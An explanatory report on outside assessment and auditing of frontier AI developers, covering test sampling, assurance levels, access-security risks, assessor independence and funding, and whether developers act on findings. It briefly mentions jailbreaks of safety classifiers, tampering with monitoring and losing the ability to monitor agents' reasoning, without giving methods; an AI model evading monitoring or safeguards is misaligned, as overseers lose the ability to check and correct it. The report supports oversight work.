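Few assessors have time to repeat all 40 tests. Suppose the company misreported 4 of them, and the assessor repeats 8 chosen at random. The probability that the first test chosen is not one of the misreported ones is 36/40. If it isn't, the probability for the second is 35/39, and so on down to 29/33 for the eighth. The product of these fractions is 0.39, so the assessor has a 39% chance of missing all four.

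If an assessor repeats eight of a company's 40 tests, chosen at random, and all eight results match what the company reported, that is weak evidence about the other 32. If the company had misreported only one test, the sample would miss it 80% of the time. If it had misreported four, the sample would miss them all 39% of the time, and the assessor would have to repeat 21 tests to bring that chance below 5%. Even if it had misreported 11, a sample of eight would miss them all slightly more than 5% of the time.

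Choosing which tests to repeat by risk can work better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors usually repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety, or close to a threshold for action. A company has most reason to misreport results that are close to a threshold. If all four misreported tests were among the ten closest to a danger threshold, an assessor who repeated any eight of those ten would always include at least two of the misreported ones.

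A sample chosen this way provides little evidence about the other 30 tests, so an assessor might choose some tests to repeat based on risk and a few at random. The company should hand over all its results before learning which tests the assessor will repeat, because otherwise it could correct only those results.

### When a conclusion expires

A true conclusion about a release stays true of that release, but it soon stops being good evidence about the product customers are using, because the company may change the model, its filters or the procedure.

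Brundage and colleagues propose that assessors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that a conclusion lapse or drop to a lower level when one of those conditions changes materially. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review decisions such as releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that can change from day to day, such as the product's behaviour. For work inside companies, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter.

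It is hard to decide which changes are material. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but there is no agreed threshold for how much an AI system's abilities must change before a new assessment is needed. If every software update voided the assessment's conclusion, it would be useless within days, but a loose rule would let a company keep citing the conclusion long after the product had changed.

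### Sound findings that mislead

Even if the company did follow its release procedure, a reader could wrongly infer that it was managing risk well overall. Brundage and colleagues describe four of these "abstraction errors", in which people draw a wrong conclusion about the whole from a sound finding about one part.

They call the first portfolio blindness. A developer has many models at once, including research prototypes, previews for partners and versions for particular customers, and the flagship may be the best behaved. A check of release procedures would have missed the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

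Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. Staff might relax a filter, give the model a new tool, or start sending some users' questions to a different model. The results of the 40 tests would then be for an earlier version of the product, even though its name and underlying model had not changed.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm inside agent software that breaks a job into many small steps. Assessing the model alone can also overstate the risk, since a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

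The fourth error is about security. A company may protect its public product with strict limits and account monitoring but leave its model weights or training systems exposed. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the filters checked during the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two leading AI companies that have had research secrets stolen, and suspect there are more.

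Their remedy is to examine three things together: the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and what it uses that hardware for, and its governance. Records of computing use matter because a large training run that nobody mentioned to the assessor would still leave computing time unaccounted for.

But a wider assessment is harder to do precisely. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the auditing proposal, told NPR that moving from one model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the result. An assessor may therefore have to choose between a fairly precise answer about one model and a rougher answer about the company. The rougher answer is often more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the company, as long as the assessor states how rough it is.

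### Four levels of assurance

Accountants and other auditors commonly offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance to tell clients how thoroughly they checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the same purpose. A higher level means more confidence in the conclusion, whether good or bad, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

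| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box use of several versions, the model's written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Grey-box use of key systems, samples of logs, safety cases, decision records and staff | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections |
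| Methods | Private tests, limited red-teaming, document review | Repeating some company tests, extensive red-teaming, interviews across departments | Constant monitoring, and review of major decisions as they happen | Several separate teams, hardware checks, and attacks on the monitoring itself |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment, and undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
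| Can miss | Abilities that take skill to elicit, and any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, secret systems and sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Possible already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

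At AAL-1, an auditor checking the release procedure would read the company's checklist and mostly take its word that staff had followed it. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some tests, compare the approvals with the release date and ask staff what happened. At AAL-3, the auditor would have watched the company make the decision. At AAL-4, the auditor should be able to tell whether the company had forged the records, or had followed the procedure for one model while secretly running another.

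Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They think the top level might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, so their methods for it include surprise inspections, rewarding whistleblowers and destroying sample chips to look for tampering.

The dates for the two highest levels depended on significant investment beginning soon, and the paper calls its cost figures highly uncertain. The figures for continuous work look low compared with the budget for Accenture's work at Anthropic, although that programme may cover much more than one audit.

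The levels are a useful shorthand, but each combines duration, access and method, and real assessments do not always match a single level on all three. An assessor could spend six months on a company's documents without testing a model, or have two weeks with full access to the weights. Assessors should therefore report these details as well as the level. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the September 2026 open letter on embedded assessors, asks assessors to disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the work. It also asks companies to let assessors publish their disagreements with one another or with the company's employees.

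An assessor might conclude with moderate assurance that the company followed the version of its release procedure in force on the release date. The assessor would add that they had repeated 8 of the 40 tests and found none misreported, had not examined models used only inside the company, and could not rule out deliberate concealment. This is less reassuring than "the company passed its audit", but readers could tell what the assessor had checked.

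### What deeper access puts at risk

Higher levels of assurance require more access, which creates security risks. An assessor might leak trade secrets, lose a password to hackers or keep a list of working jailbreaks on a poorly protected laptop. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. They did this for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops with assessors, developers and security specialists. Google supported the project.

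They rate a risk high if the access is a main route to the harm and the harm would be much harder to cause without it; medium if the access makes the harm noticeably easier to cause; and low if the access contributes only indirectly. The table gives a selection from their matrix.

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the work |
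|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing answers | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High | Not rated |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High | Not rated |
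| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Permission to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access overall. Asking questions and seeing test results are the least dangerous, but each has a high rating in one column. Even someone who can only ask questions could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models.

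The matrix separates kinds of access that people often lump together. Hurel and colleagues also use three access levels, AL1 to AL3, from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). These correspond roughly to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They are easy to confuse with assurance levels, but an assessor with AL3 access to one model for a week would still be far from AAL-3, because they would know little about the rest of the company.

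An assessor checking the release procedure would need test results, which the matrix rates high for accidental exposure, and enough use of the model to repeat some tests. The matrix has no row for minutes, approvals or interviews, although these are the main evidence about governance. Leaks of that material could embarrass a company or reveal its plans, but would not let anyone copy the model. Worry about weight theft therefore gives a developer little reason to refuse this kind of assessment.

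Some of the dangers are well documented. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025, Google reported that hackers had stolen credentials from a trusted chatbot supplier and used them to take data from companies that used Salesforce's business software. An Anthropic contractor left a folder of guidance for training the company's AI open to anyone.

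Only the LLaMA case involved people who had access for research, and Meta had given them the whole model rather than access to it on Meta's own computers. Hurel and colleagues say that not all of their examples come from outside assessments and that some of the risks are still theoretical. Their ratings are also only indicative. The evidence supports careful controls but does not show that professional assessors are a common source of leaks.

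Many of the controls are ordinary security practice, such as passwords that expire automatically and systems that stop assessors from copying files out. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the practice of "clean teams" from company mergers. A clean team is a few people who read the most sensitive material and are kept away from decisions where knowing it could create a conflict of interest.

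### Keeping both sides' secrets

Assessors also have secrets, chiefly private test questions that would lose their value if a developer trained a model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy".

One approach uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects data even from the machine's operator. The developer puts in the model and the assessor puts in the test. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results both sides agreed to share, which keeps the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the assessor.

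Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with the PySyft software, though by January 2026 only on small systems not in commercial use. Google DeepMind has since started a pilot of what it calls the first double-blind AI evaluations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the aim as building trust in private benchmarks by running them in cryptographically secure environments.

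An enclave can protect a test but cannot fix flaws in its design. The assessor also needs a way to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's output that help to identify it. None of this would help with the parts of the release procedure that depend on interviews and approvals. For those, the assessor still needs someone to talk to and a room to read documents in.

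### Testing a claim or auditing a company

The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower view of outside assessment. Its report gives outsiders three main jobs: confirming that a developer's own tests and reasoning are sound, testing the same claims with different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. It deliberately leaves out wider auditing and regulatory compliance checks. In this view, outsiders complement the developer's internal processes but do not replace them, and the developer decides when and how deeply to involve them based on what is most likely to produce useful results.

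There are good arguments for this. Internal teams know their systems better than outsiders do, and few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. Repeating every test would be expensive, and the assessor might need access to commercially sensitive methods to do it properly. A short check of one important test can also produce a clearer answer than a broad review of the company.

The weakness is that the developer has so much say over when anyone checks its results. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, but the developer's own tests determine how far away the model seems to be. If the company had misreported 4 of its 40 tests, those results might be why it decided that a light check was enough.

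An assessor with this narrower scope could find out whether the 40 tests were well designed and whether their results supported the release. Checking whether the executive approved the release in time, or whether staff felt pressure to sign, is closer to the auditing that the report leaves out. The case for an audit is stronger for claims about how a company behaves. Neither side is neutral, since the forum represents the companies that outsiders would examine and several advocates of full audits work for assessors.

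GovAI recommends that developers begin with at least three areas: how they monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. These areas cover much of the internal risk that release tests miss, without requiring assessors to examine the whole company at once.

The White House accord calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. The public can't tell from either title how much assurance to expect. An evaluator with a few weeks and a handful of documents might provide AAL-1, while one with months of access to records and staff could reach AAL-2.

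### Where three real assessments fall

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report is the clearest case, because Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read the unredacted report, a kind of document the framework associates with AAL-2, but AAL-1 seems right because METR relied heavily on Anthropic's statements about a single model.

Brundage and colleagues mention the outside review of gpt-oss in the same passage but don't give it a level. The review fits the scale poorly because METR advised OpenAI on tests that OpenAI ran itself, whereas an AAL-1 auditor would run some private tests. The framework is also mainly for models whose weights are not public, and gpt-oss's weights are.

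METR's current work inside Anthropic began after the proposal came out, so the proposal does not classify it. AAL-2 is the closest fit because METR has broad access and an open-ended stay. The work does not meet AAL-3 because Anthropic withholds some information and one small team cannot watch every major decision. METR could find careless work or a gap between policy and practice, but it would be less likely to expose a determined, well-hidden deception.

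Transluce's first phase at OpenAI looks more like AAL-1, although it is described as "embedded". Transluce will see more documents than many AAL-1 assessors would, but in six weeks it will have little time to check them against what happens elsewhere in the company. The longer assessment planned after it could reach AAL-2 if OpenAI provides the records and staff that Transluce needs.

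## Money, contracts and the independence of assessors

An assurance level indicates how thoroughly an assessor checked, but not whether the assessor had reasons to go easy on the developer. Most of those reasons come from terms the two sides agree on before the work starts, and the developer usually has more bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms to assessors.

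### How a developer can influence an assessor

A developer that chooses its own assessor can bias the result without putting pressure on anyone. Suppose five honest assessors each have a 20% chance of overlooking a serious flaw, independently of one another. If the developer picks one at random, the flaw has a 20% chance of going unnoticed. If it could ask all five for their views and then hire one who saw no problem, that chance would rise to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

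There is no well-documented case of an AI developer shopping around for an assessor that will accept better terms. But OpenAI chose its four embedded assessors and gave each of them different terms, which Mother Jones considers incompatible with a truly independent investigation. Transluce says OpenAI can also screen the assessors' individual staff over security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, although a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that developers have less to gain from shopping around.

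The most familiar threat to an assessor's independence is being paid by the developer it assesses. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic is funding Accenture's embedded work directly because it considers the work urgent, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so a harsh report could put two sources of income at risk. NPR found that the companies did not mention this deal in their press releases. A contract can easily forbid fees that depend on the findings, but unless somebody else pays, the assessor will still hope for another contract from the developer.

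An assessor that refuses payment still needs access to the developer's models. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and some free computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also admitted that its need for good relations made it resist redactions less firmly in its pilot at four companies. This is probably the best-documented case of a developer's influence on an assessor, and the public knows about it only because METR disclosed it. A developer could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed period whatever the assessor finds, and by publishing its reasons if it ends the arrangement early.

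Developers also set the scope and timing of assessments. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. A rushed assessor is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that doesn't exist, so short deadlines tend to make models look safer even if nobody intends it. Assessors could refuse to work below a minimum period, but a small organisation that refuses may be left out. A legal minimum would apply to every developer, which is partly why Kokotajlo wants one.

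Developers who control publication can bias the whole public record as well as individual reports. If outsiders carry out ten assessments and developers block the three worst, readers see seven fairly good results and don't know that any are missing. In METR's pilot, for example, a company could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing. Medical researchers address a similar problem by registering trials before they begin. AI assessors could do the same, so that readers could tell when an assessment never led to a report.

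Finally, a developer can hire the assessor's staff. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, writes that the few people with the right skills often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that one member of the METR team that assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The talks gave that person a reason to please the company, but METR disclosed them, and there is no sign that they softened the report, since its findings were awkward for Anthropic.

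People also move from AI developers to the organisations that assess them. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the evaluations and infrastructure for METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on how AI might persuade people, is listed as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman does not show that either person's history affected the results. A former employee may know where to look for problems but may also have friends at the company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees may also hold shares they cannot yet sell.

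Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and assessors, and OpenAI's programme for embedded assessors includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Long periods would make qualified assessors harder to find in such a small field. METR says its new policy balances "required skills and potential bias". It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of the companies. A cooling-off period would not resolve a conflict arising from a friendship or marriage, so those assessors would have to stay out of the relevant work or at least disclose the connection.

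### How much money assessors have

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR received in the whole of 2024. The comparison shows rapid growth but may exaggerate it, because donors can spread a commitment over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It accepts free use of AI companies' products but takes no payment from the companies or their employees.

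Commercial assessors are growing as well. Vals AI, which builds industry-specific tests for AI models, went from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will presumably want a return. That need not corrupt its tests, but it gives the company a reason to avoid losing customers, one that a charity doesn't have.

Brundage's own organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), works on audit standards but does not carry out audits. By January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Kahn lists the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, among its donors. An insurer that writes standards would benefit if more companies had to prove they met those standards. AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former employees of leading AI companies,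 though not from executives, whereas METR would have refused the money from current employees.

These sums are small compared with what a developer can spend. Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in the Accenture partnership, nearly three times what METR raised in those six months. If other developers follow Anthropic's example, most of the money for outside assessment will come from the companies being assessed.

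### Who should pay

| Source of money | Who would choose the assessor | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessed company | The company | It can pay immediately and has plenty of money | The assessor fears losing a client |
| Donors | Usually the company, because it still controls access | The company cannot punish the assessor by withholding a fee | Donations can stop, and donors may have interests of their own |
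| A voluntary pooled fund | The fund | No assessor depends on one company's fees | Companies can stop contributing or try to influence the fund |
| A compulsory levy or taxes | A public body, or a fund it supervises | Companies cannot withdraw | It needs legislation and continued political support |

People who object to companies paying their assessors often cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. As Koivula and Tlaie recount, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards conclusions that managers like, even without outright fraud.

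Enron's auditor also earned consulting fees from the company, which makes its position closer to Accenture's than to that of a firm that only tests models. An auditor that also sells consulting to a company has much more to lose by criticising it than one paid only for the audit. Accenture's work for Anthropic is public, and there is no evidence that it has softened any findings, but a developer could avoid this problem by choosing a firm that does no other business with it.

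After Enron, the United States created a board to inspect financial auditors and punish bad work, but companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an assessor's accreditation. They also call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay assessors. Supervision would help most with careless or dishonest reports, and less with an assessor who does competent work but tends to give the client the benefit of the doubt.

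Koivula and Tlaie prefer to separate the payer from the assessor. Each leading company would put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. In 2025, when that spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each contribution would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large listed companies pay for financial audits. Even $10 million would cover several moderate-assurance audits at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate.

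An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, should recruit the first contributors and provide the initial money. That would get the fund started quickly, but the companies would need to give up control soon afterwards. Otherwise they could jointly favour lenient assessors, and the fund would have replaced one client's influence with that of the whole industry. A company unhappy with its results could also stop paying into a voluntary fund, a problem that a levy would solve.

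They would also have assessors rotate between companies after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must. This prevents relationships from becoming too comfortable, but a new assessor needs time to learn a company's systems. With so few qualified organisations, the replacement might also be less capable.

Koivula and Tlaie take their other model from TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person and injuring several others, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. An inspector who also insures boilers has a financial reason to be strict, because they have to pay if a boiler they passed explodes.

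AI insurers could create a similar incentive by charging less for well-assessed systems or refusing to cover the rest. But AI failures are harder to insure than boiler explosions, which happen one at a time and often enough for insurers to estimate the risk. A serious AI failure could affect many customers at once, and insurers have little past experience from which to set a price. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think the approach also needs strong liability laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause.

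Philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far. It is better than a fee from the assessed company, but donors can stop giving and may have investments in AI. Bak-Coleman complains that the assessors' own standard on independence does not require them to disclose their donors' AI investments. Donations also leave the company in control of access. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that, without government oversight, assessors could come to depend on the big AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom promotes a licensing scheme for assessors, so Freedman is arguing for his own organisation's policy, but Andersen had the same incentive he describes.

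### The five conditions in the September letter

In its open letter of 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set out five conditions for embedded assessment:

1. Assessors must be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies must not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with employees.
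3. Assessors should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions for specific reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies must not retaliate against assessors for unflattering conclusions. This includes lawsuits, and assessors need funding that would continue after such a report.
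5. Assessors should have the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to staff privately.

Several signatories run organisations that would gain work if developers agreed to the conditions. But some assessors would lose business, because the conditions exclude firms that also sell other services to the developer they assess. Accenture's second deal with Anthropic appears to break that rule. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce does not fully meet the conditions on publication and access. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting all the conditions.

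### AEF-1 and its gaps

The letter gives AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum published this set of minimum operating conditions in 2025. The Forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI and the research organisation RAND, and the European Union's AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

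Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the assessor. The assessor must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer owns in the assessor. One item on a checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

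METR, Transluce and SecureBio have adopted the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio's checklist for GPT-6 Astra shows why this is useful, because it let readers see that SecureBio had a fifth of the recommended time. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI. In other cases, outsiders have much less information. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to twelve evaluation projects, but had to judge independence from outward signs because the contracts were not public.

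Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has large gaps. Its employment question covers only people who work for the assessor and the developer at the same time, so METR could truthfully answer "no" while one of its assessors was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks anyway, but a less scrupulous assessor could have answered "no" without mentioning them. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. This criticism is hard to rebut. A simple remedy would be for the checklist to ask about recent jobs, consulting and current job offers.

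AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the assessor, as long as the assessor discloses the competitor's stake. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still has that stake or any control. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. An assessor with such ties to both companies could be too harsh on OpenAI, or too lenient in the hope of a better offer.

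Two American heart associations restrict voting on the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI assessor with a similar conflict of interest could give technical advice and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

The hope of future access is the hardest threat to assessors' independence to remove. Even if assessors disclose every term of their present contract, they cannot disclose whether the developer will invite them back. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot deal with this problem. A better checklist probably couldn't either, because developers would still be free to choose their assessors.

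### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

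Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any.

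Wang gave a different account, saying OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), she said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

OpenAI says all three dismissed employees broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising safety concerns. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR. But KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment. OpenAI has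 not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the employees leaked secrets, broke a minor rule, or did neither.

On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors, although the assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

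The dismissals could make an assessor's work harder even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who do not know which conversations led to a colleague's dismissal may avoid talking to outsiders altogether. The letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, a request that Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, called a key early test. OpenAI's November programme gave staff clearer rules for talking to embedded assessors, but the rules depend on OpenAI's approval or involvement, so someone who wants to report a problem without the company knowing has little reason to feel safer.

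## What developers do with the findings

The developer usually decides how to respond to an assessment, so even an independent assessor can report a serious flaw without anything changing. Patricia Paskov of AVERI described the intended process to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the developer decides whether to release a model. Outsiders can often read about the first tests, but they have a much harder time finding out what the developer did afterwards.

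### How the Belfer Center study counted responses

In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure how often developers visibly act on outside findings. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

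They then kept only adverse findings, meaning those that were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard according to developers' own safety frameworks. Of these 211 findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. Because the hazards come from developers' own documents, a developer cannot easily object that its critics invented them.

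The last step was to check whether the company had responded to each finding. A response counted only if the company had taken a specific and proportionate measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

Suppose university researchers show that a chatbot will help users plan a break-in to a computer network if they claim to be security students. If the company announces that it has retrained a filter because of the report, that counts as a response. A statement that the company constantly improves its safeguards does not count, because it is not specific. Retraining the filter also does not count if the company keeps it quiet or announces it without mentioning the researchers. If the researchers had shown that dozens of false identities worked, a patch for the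 student story alone would be specific but hardly proportionate.

Of the 179 significant findings, 154 (86%) had no response that met this definition. The researchers also documented policymakers taking up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

### What the 86% measures

For 154 of the 179 serious problems (86%), Casper and colleagues found no public evidence of a fix. Developers may have fixed some of these without disclosing it, so the study does not show how many remain unfixed. If they had privately fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 problems, or 57%. If they had privately fixed all of them, the published result would still be 86%.

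Contracts are one reason a fix may stay private. In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under the agreements, the tester's work is confidential, including the outputs of any unreleased model version, and the tester needs OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. If a tester finds a flaw in an early version and OpenAI fixes it before launch, the flawed version never becomes public, so the tester needs permission to describe what improved. Without permission, the finding would be missing from any study of published reports, whether OpenAI had fixed the flaw or ignored it.

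A company may also fix a published flaw without crediting anyone, perhaps because several people reported it or because a new round of training dealt with many weaknesses at once. Some findings may have needed no new measure. If a test shows that a model knows dangerous biology, for example, the company may already have filters that keep customers from using that knowledge. Companies also had little time to respond to the latest reports, which date from August 2026, because the researchers published in November.

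Some of the 25 documented responses may not be successful fixes, because a company can announce a measure that does not work. For example, the UK AI Security Institute could not check OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

Other research based on public documents has the same difficulty. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, says it probably underestimates what companies do in private. The researchers contacted 178 companies to let them correct the record. The study suggests that later work use interviews to learn about private practices, and incident reports or enforcement actions as independent evidence.

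Researchers could check flaws in models more directly by taking a random sample of the 154 findings and repeating the original tests on the developers' current products. This would give a rough idea of how many flaws remain, but it would not show why the others had gone.

Until somebody does this, the 86% is a poor guide to how many problems remain but good evidence of weak public accountability. A customer or regulator who reads about a serious finding usually cannot tell whether the developer acted on it, because a developer that says nothing may still have fixed the problem. Developers that have fixed a problem could often say so in a sentence or two of their next system card, without revealing the details.

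### Cases where a finding changed something

Some findings clearly led to changes. The evidence that a finding caused a change is strongest when the change addresses the specific flaw reported, follows soon after the report, and is confirmed by more than one party. The table applies these criteria to five cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Finding | What changed | Evidence that the finding caused it |
|---|---|---|
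| CAISI's two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI fixed both within one business day of the report | Strong, because the fix matched the flaws and came almost at once |
| A universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards | Fairly strong, although the details come from Anthropic |
| METR's recommendations on gpt-oss | OpenAI improved its tests of how dangerous the model could become | Strong, because METR and OpenAI both recorded the changes |
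| METR's questions about how Anthropic trained its models | Anthropic corrected parts of its sabotage risk report | Strong, because Anthropic investigated only after METR asked for details |
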